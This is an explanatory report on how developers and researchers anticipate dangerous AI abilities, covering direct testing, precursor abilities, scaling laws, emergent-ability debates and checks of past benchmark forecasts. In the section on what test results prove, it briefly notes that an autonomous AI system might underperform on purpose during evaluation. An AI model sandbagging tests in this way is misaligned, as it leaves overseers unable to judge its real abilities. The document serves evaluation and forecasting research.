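# Direct testing and trend extrapolation as ways to anticipate dangerous AI abilities

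## Testing, extrapolating and asking experts

AI developers, governments and independent researchers want to know whether AI systems can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon, or speed up AI research itself. These abilities come from training a large neural network on text and other data, not from explicit programming, and they appear whether or not anyone wanted them. Developers learn what a system can do when they test it, "and sometimes not even then", as Barnett and Thiergart write in *Declare and Justify* (2024).

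The three main ways to anticipate dangerous AI abilities are direct testing, trend extrapolation and asking experts. In a direct test, a model attempts tasks that represent a dangerous ability, or people attempt them with the model's help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives models a set of hacking tasks in sealed-off computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates from the results that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

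Trend extrapolation means predicting a future ability by extending a fitted relation between scores and another variable, such as time or the computing power used in training. For example, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Extending that curve into the following year would give a forecast of the length of task models could complete by then.

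An expert forecast is a probability or a date given by specialists or practised forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, cites a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning expert gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate all tasks by 2048, and all occupations by 2120. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the 72-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the framing of the question.

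Direct evaluation yields mechanistic evidence in the sense that an observer watches a model perform the steps that would lead to harm, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it, and breaking in. This differs from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network that produce its answers. A tester can establish that a model breaks into computers without knowing anything about how the network does it.

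### Existing models and future ones

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart distinguish measuring an existing model from forecasting what a later model will be able to do. People often expect tests to do both at once.

To test an existing model, evaluators identify how it could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by withholding the model or halting further training until someone has dealt with the risk.

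Direct testing requires a model that already exists. Extrapolation and expert forecasts are designed to anticipate the abilities of future models, and they add little about a finished model, which anyone with access can test. In 2025, Open Philanthropy described evaluations as closer to snapshots of current performance than to guides to future development. Developers still use tests to anticipate future abilities, but this requires an assumption about the order in which abilities appear, and most of the problems with the approach come from that assumption.

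### What success and failure on a test prove

Even for a model that exists, a test can set a lower bound on its ability but not an upper one, as Barnett and Thiergart put it. A model that breaks into a test system can break into similar systems, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of memory flaw on a standard hacking benchmark. When other researchers ran the same model with better software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

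How much an unexplained failure matters depends on who else might succeed where the evaluators did not. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. This is feasible in principle, because a developer can test versions without safety training or train a copy specifically to hack. It gets much harder against a well-funded state, or against any attacker once the model's weights leak. If the worry is a system acting on its own, evaluators have to reach the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have. Such a system might also underperform on purpose.

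A success can also mislead, because it shows only that the model can do the proxy task, which may be much easier than the real one. Open Philanthropy pointed out that Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days, does not directly test whether a model can discover the rare, previously unknown flaws that elite attackers use. It wanted tests hard enough to "rule in" a serious risk. A high score on an easy test leaves open whether the model is dangerous, though a low score is mildly reassuring.

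### The precursor assumption

Developers use tests of current models to predict what future models will be able to do by looking for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They choose the precursors, design proxy tasks for them and test each new model. If the precursors are absent, the developer assumes that it can safely scale up somewhat further before testing again. If they appear, it stops scaling until adequate precautions are in place. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both included a margin of this kind, called a "safety buffer", in early versions of their safety rules.

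Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways that testing for a precursor to a dangerous ability can fail to give warning. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that a model passes one scheduled test and gains the dangerous ability before the next. The model may gain the dangerous ability without the precursor, by a route nobody had thought of. Or some third factor may produce both at the same time. More computing power can close the gap, but so can a better training algorithm or a better way of using a finished model, either of which can improve both abilities at once.

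One reply is to pick precursors that the danger logically requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursors this way, as "but for" skills without which the harmful action is impossible. Some orderings do look safe to assume, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But someone still has to show that a given skill is indispensable. Even then, a developer needs to know how long after the precursor the dangerous ability will arrive, and necessity establishes only the order. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it remains unclear whether precursors will always precede and predict dangerous abilities.

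*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on a very small scale. Howe trained 30 tiny language models on an artificial language, identical except for their random starting point. The ability to be forecast was induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same item earlier in the text. Howe used as a precursor a component inside the network that attends to the preceding item, so the forecast came from interpretability rather than from a test of behaviour. The component formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability did, about 15% of the run, and the order in which the 30 models formed it matched almost exactly the order in which they acquired induction.

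Howe then tested the alarm on a second language, in which attending to the preceding item is useful in itself. In all ten runs, which were designed so that induction could not develop, the precursor still formed and set off a false alarm. An alarm that also required an early behavioural sign of copying gave no false alarms in those runs. The result applies to larger systems only by analogy, but it is worrying because a precursor can be necessary for an ability, reliably come before it, and still be useless as a warning if it also forms for other reasons. Howe could discover this by creating runs in which the ability never developed, but nobody has a comparable set of large models.

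### Scaling laws and S-shaped curves

Extrapolation avoids the choice of precursors and relies on the shape of a curve instead. The best-established curve concerns training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating loss to the model's size, its training data or its training compute. A common form is

L = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never passes, and α says how fast it gets there. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such laws, without the floor, to trends that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope differs between experimental regimes, so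 a scaling law is a local empirical model and no universal theorem.

The danger depends on which tasks a model can do, not on its training loss. Scores on tasks usually follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Forecasters therefore often work in two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out. They use a power law to predict loss from compute, then an S-curve to predict score from loss.

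Extrapolation is difficult at the flat bottom of the curve, where scores are near zero. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by ten. Five models, each with ten times the compute of the last, might then score 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. The odds improve at a constant rate, but on a test of 100 questions the two smallest models would get about one answer right between them, and a forecaster who had only those two results would see no trend.

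In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately small models' scores predict a larger model's score. They used Delphi, a series of similar models trained with increasing compute, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. A standard curve fitted to models with a thousandth of its compute or less underestimated this score by 13 percentage points, and adding models with up to a tenth of its compute improved the forecast by only one point. The researchers then gave the small models hints, which raised their scores above the floor. They fitted one curve to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict the largest model's score without hints. This forecast was within 3 points of the actual score.

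Claims that benchmark scores are predictable conflict less than they seem to with claims that they are not. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy scales predictably with training compute, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a simple law of compute that fits accuracy directly once models do better than chance. A forecast of a dangerous ability, however, is most valuable before models do better than chance.

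### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

Weather forecasters have an established way of scoring warnings, which we can apply to AI with some adjustment by comparing whether anyone warned of an ability with whether it arrived.

| | Ability arrives | Ability does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Correct warning | False alarm |
| No warning | Missed ability | Correct all-clear |

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that when American forecasters warned of a tornado in advance, their lead time averaged 18.8 minutes between 1986 and 2011.

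Their study also shows why none of these numbers is enough on its own. From 2012 the weather service seems to have put more weight on avoiding false alarms. False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes with an advance warning, from about two thirds to about half in the last few years of the data. The forecasters' underlying skill hardly changed, but they required more evidence before issuing a warning. An AI developer faces the same choice when it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger precautions are due. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false ones.

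Brooks and Correia also consider a system that spots every tornado just after it touches down. If late warnings count as hits, the system has a perfect record even though it never warns anyone in advance. Direct evaluation of a finished model is much the same. The model already has any ability the evaluation reveals, so the lead time is zero. The developer may still have time before release, which can be enough to prevent misuse, provided nobody steals the model. It may not be enough if the danger lies in training the system or using it inside the company.

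Correct all-clears are hard to count even for tornadoes, because there is no natural number of occasions on which nothing happened, and Brooks and Correia had to assume one. With AI, false alarms are also hard to identify. An ability that has not appeared may simply be late, so a warning can be shown to be wrong only if it names a date or a particular model.

### A worked example

Dates usually come out of a doubling calculation. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Suppose that the best model's time horizon at hacking is 1 hour, and that a government has decided that 8 hours is the threshold for stronger precautions. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8). In general,

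months remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The threshold is 24 months away by the earlier estimate and about 14 by the later one. If the faster trend held, a government that had issued a warning and planned for month 24 would still have its precautions ready about ten months late.

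The extrapolation also depends on its starting point, which comes from a direct evaluation. If the evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability and its real horizon is 2 hours, only two doublings remain, which would take 16 months at the slower rate or a little over 9 at the faster. An error in the threshold can also shorten the estimate. If 4-hour tasks are already dangerous, there is another doubling fewer to go.

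This arithmetic does not show whether the doubling time will hold. AISI says that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

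## Emergent abilities: sudden jumps on language-model tests

Trend extrapolation works only if weaker models show some sign of what stronger ones will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Google researchers, described dozens of abilities that seemed to give no such sign. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score for such an ability stays at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply.

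Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" come from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems before the question and gives the model no further training. Many of the tasks belong to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. One BIG-Bench test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did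 much better.

The Word in Context test, which asks about the meaning of a word in different sentences, shows how easily people can misread scores that stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on it when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and without the proposed change.

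Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Two of them had to agree on each task they labelled emergent, because "near-random" has no fixed meaning. BIG-Bench's creators had earlier proposed numerical indicators of "linearity" and "breakthroughness", according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Wei and colleagues listed 25 tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 that emerged with PaLM, together nearly a third of the total. On another 45, including sudoku and program synthesis, no model of the time beat chance. The type of task did little to predict which tasks would jump. Arithmetic, the most famous example, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

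Some techniques for improving a model's performance were also emergent. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Someone who tested these techniques only on small models would have had reason to discard them.

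The amount of compute needed for an ability to appear varies between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, despite having more parameters and using more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that as models grow, they steadily get better at choosing each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer turns this steady improvement into a steep one. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent of each other,

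score ≈ (accuracy per token)^L

The same arithmetic applies to a task with several steps. If a ten-step answer counts only when every step is right, the scores are:

| Accuracy per step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 50% to 70% accuracy per step is a large improvement, but it barely changes the score in the right-hand column. On a test of 100 problems, a model with 60% accuracy per step would more likely than not get every one wrong. Going from 80% to 95% per step then raises the score from 11% to 60%, which looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

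Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Accuracy showed the familiar jump on longer answers. Performance improved smoothly with size when they used token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, which the original tests had too few problems to detect.

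For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had annotated on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. How much this proves depends on how many tasks are scored with those two metrics, since most claims would involve widely used metrics anyway. For a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

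The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. A family of small networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size. When the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly as they got larger.

Testing only a few model sizes can have a similar effect. The Gopher family, from Google's sister company DeepMind, has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the larger model took about 43 times as much compute as the smaller one. Gopher's MMLU score rises somewhere in that gap, but the data don't show whether it rose gradually or all at once.

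Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even while accuracy was flat, so the small models were making progress that accuracy didn't measure. But they also found that three tasks with written answers still showed a jump under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's wording with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues countered that BLEU and one version of ROUGE can also make gradual improvement look sudden. BLEU, for example, can give zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference.

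Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

### When only the finished task counts

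Changing the metric makes a curve smoother but does not make a dangerous ability arrive more gradually. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters to policymakers may itself be all-or-nothing. An attacker who needs ten steps to break into a network gets nothing from the first nine. If a model carries out the attack alone, the right-hand column of the table describes the harm, which rises more than fivefold as the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%.

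The underlying improvement may be smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, while the useful ability still appears suddenly, as Wei and colleagues argue. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could have predicted the jump. If evaluators know that a task has ten equally hard steps, they can calculate that a model will complete it half the time once it gets about 93% of steps right, and they can track its per-step accuracy from much lower levels. For a task of 50 such steps, the model would need to get 98.6% right.

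This requires more knowledge than evaluators usually have. Real steps are not equally hard, so an average over them can be badly misleading. A model that gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time has an average accuracy of about 90%. The table gives a score of 35% for that average, but the model completes the task less than 5% of the time. When a later model learns the tenth step, its average rises by at most ten percentage points, but its chance of completing the task may rise twentyfold. A forecast therefore needs a separate score for each step, especially the hardest.

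All-or-nothing scoring can also understate how dangerous a model is. A person working with the model may be able to repair a failed step, so even partial progress can be dangerous. A model with an 11% chance of completing an attack would look weak on a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, if nobody notices the failures.

Scoring rules may not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss one hypothesis that they find interesting and think deserves more study. It holds that language consists of many separate subskills and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. A task that requires a particular combination would become possible only once a network had learned every subskill in it. Another proposal is that the scaling law can change abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that this and their own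 account could both be true, with some jumps real and others due to the metric.

### Smooth loss, uneven scores

The best-known success in predicting task performance came from OpenAI, which used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's score on coding problems before its training finished. According to Snell and colleagues, GPT-4 used 1,000 times as much compute as those models. But they class the forecast as a prediction made after emergence, because the smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

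Scores can change unpredictably in several ways even when loss falls smoothly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice questions, which should be among the easiest cases to predict. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced each step of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into its final score.

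Multiple-choice scores proved hard to predict because they also depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a scaling law that predicted the 40% perfectly would not predict the score without knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. Those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct option.

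On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer with the listed alternatives, that share fell to about 40%, and converting to accuracy lowered it further. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 work, did not help, because it also depends on the wrong options. Averaging over many questions does not help either, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another can change whether the model gets a question right, with no offsetting change on other questions. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, so it might be possible to fit trends for the wrong ones as well, but nobody had yet shown that such trends extrapolate.

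Smoother metrics do not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with sizes from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared loss with scores on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The jump on the exam questions remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. Snell and colleagues also saw jumps under a probability-based metric, on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

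Developers can predict loss well, so if they knew the loss at which a dangerous ability began, they could calculate when the next model would reach it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by watching models cross it, which can't be done for an ability that no model has yet shown. Their figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenisation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that later work found that loss corresponds to ability across changes of size, architecture and even tokenisation, as long as the training data stay the same. A developer that changes its data between models, as most do, would have to find the threshold again.

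In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported successful scaling laws, to see how often such relations between loss and score are simple enough to use. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, varied noisily, showed no trend, or improved suddenly at larger scales.

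The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On a set of conversational questions, one training corpus looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Trends on the same task could also differ between projects. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean scaling law in one project's models but rose and fell in the other's, where the researchers had used fewer answer options.

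The 39% is a share of 46 ordinary language tests in one set of experiments, not the chance that a forecast of hacking ability will work. In at least one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the range of models tested was too narrow. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted in 2024 that averages over dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than single tasks. That helps with forecasting general progress, but a safety threshold usually concerns one ability, which may not follow the average even when the average rises as predicted.

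### Forecasting a jump from the flat part

Snell and colleagues tackled the hardest version of the problem, which is to predict when later models will start to beat chance using only models that score no better than chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, so the jump shows up in weaker models, and with more examples it shows up in even weaker ones.

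The researchers describe the score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They fine-tune small models with different amounts of data D and fit a curve for how E moves:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To predict where the jump will come without fine-tuning, they then extrapolate the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning raises small models' scores above the floor, which gives researchers a trend to extend, just as the hints did when they helped predict Delphi's score on word problems.

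They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the curves using partly trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model that had not yet improved on four standard tests, then checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which had improved. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss, their standard for success. They also left out the more advanced small models to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict the jump using about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it on MMLU and on GSM8K, the word-problem test, and about half on the other two tests.

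A factor of four in compute may be enough to be useful, because it gives about a year of warning if a developer increases the compute of its largest models fourfold each year. But the standard for success is fairly generous. Snell and colleagues also forecast a jump on the difficult coding benchmark APPS at 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss at the predicted jump differed by about 0.15 from that of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, so an error of 0.1 would be large for a big model. They could not check the forecast because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed.

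It is also unclear how well the method would work for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning needs a supply of worked examples, and training on a single task may be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as breaking into networks. Snell and colleagues raise the second problem and also warn that a model with a different architecture or training method may have different abilities at the same loss.

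In all of these forecasts, the jump depends on the model's size or loss, but part of it may be luck. Each point on Wei and colleagues' graphs represents a single model. Suppose that whether a training run acquires an ability depends on its random starting point, and that the chance of acquiring it is 10% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. The average over many runs would rise steadily, but a developer that trained one model of each size would see an abrupt jump at a partly random size. Howe's 30 tiny models did acquire induction at different times. Repeating the experiment with the largest models would be far too expensive, so the size of this effect in them is unknown.

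One response is to estimate the best score that models can reach with a given amount of training compute, instead of predicting each model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

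The researchers tested whether the boundaries hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. On the mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving up, as newer models did better with the same compute.

This is reassuring about four benchmarks, but only over short periods, most of them three months long. The researchers also compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. The check therefore shows whether better methods have raised the ceiling for models of an existing size, but not whether the curve can predict what a larger model will do. Better methods had raised the ceiling for mathematics, and hacking is probably more like mathematics in this respect than like a test of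 general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training recipe could move any of the boundaries, which they would discover when too many new models scored above the old boundary.

### Signs inside the network

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning makes a jump happen earlier. It may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that is already there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions. If an ability forms inside a model before it affects the answers, they might be able to detect it before the jump.

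Induction heads are the best-known example in language models. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head selects what followed the first "Ada" and makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before it. Howe used this earlier head as a precursor. It can form while the model's behaviour hardly changes, because it does not do the copying itself.

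*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the work on induction heads in language models to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. That study found that induction heads form during a short stretch early in training, when models also get much better at using earlier text. This is good evidence about what causes the jump. It gives little warning, though, because the mechanism and the behaviour appear together, and Howe got a warning only by watching for the earlier head.

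In "grokking", the delay is longer. A small network learning a simple kind of arithmetic may quickly get every training example right while still guessing on new ones. With much more training, it can become near-perfect on new problems too. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had done this with modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. They found it had learned a general method, based on sines and cosines, in addition to memorising answers. They then measured how well the network did with only the parts of its computation used by the general method, and how much worse it did without them. These progress measures changed gradually while the score on new problems was still flat.

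However, the researchers could construct these measures only after working out what the fully trained network was doing. They could then go back and see the method forming, but someone watching the network for the first time would not have known what to measure. Du and colleagues think something similar to grokking may happen in large models, which could master a particular pattern, such as addition, while still predicting most of their training text poorly. They offer this as a possible explanation for their loss thresholds but did not look inside their models to test it.

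A smaller model may also show no sign of an ability that larger models have. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls an ability mechanistically emergent when large models use a mechanism that differs in kind from the one in small models. No measurement of the small model's mechanism would then reveal the large model's, although the new mechanism might still appear partway through the large model's own training.

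Prediction from internal signs has therefore worked in small networks, for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understood. Even there, Howe's simpler alarm was prone to false positives. Predicting hacking ability this way would require knowing which internal components a model needs to plan and carry out an attack, and nobody understands those as well as researchers understand the components for copying a name.

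## Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2022 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to check because they include a number and a date. Researchers have collected several sets of these forecasts since 2022, some from people and some from fitted curves, and many of the dates have now passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered the largest early set in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts, in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They had incentives to be accurate and also to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and four of those asked about AI's performance on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*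 gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
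| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four outcomes are not independent, because someone who underestimated AI progress in general would get all four wrong. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large error than of four.

The participants expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

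The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either one. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. This comparison is weak evidence that extending the trend would have beaten people on the AI questions, since it covers all 38 questions. The algorithms did well partly because many of those questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

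Forecasting Research Institute staff found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, so these results are of little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey had much better results. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best AI scores at the end of the year, and 421 responded. They were mostly junior, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the answers:

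| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better.

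The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous ability. A few dozen respondents had explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error. Some respondents argued only that the exercises were hard, without extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would bring scrutiny. Many forecasts of this kind are about the best published score, so forecasters have to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

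The forecasters' prediction for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. They had argued that software tasks suit the new reasoning models, that companies optimise specifically for this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. Errors in the benchmark probably affect only 5–10% of the problems, and the models Epoch had tested could, between them, solve 87%.

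Respondents had mixed results on questions about consequences rather than scores. OpenAI rated its models' risks on a scale from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the hacking rating would rise from low to medium during the year and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would too, and both did. Respondents underestimated the risk from biology (discussed in a later section). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

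These respondents forecast over a shorter period than the tournament's participants, and most were already convinced that AI was moving fast. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. Within the survey, however, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the rest but were not significantly more or less accurate.

### Who was too slow and who was too optimistic

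In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and not by much, since what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

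Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In both cases he predicted higher scores than most of the panel did.

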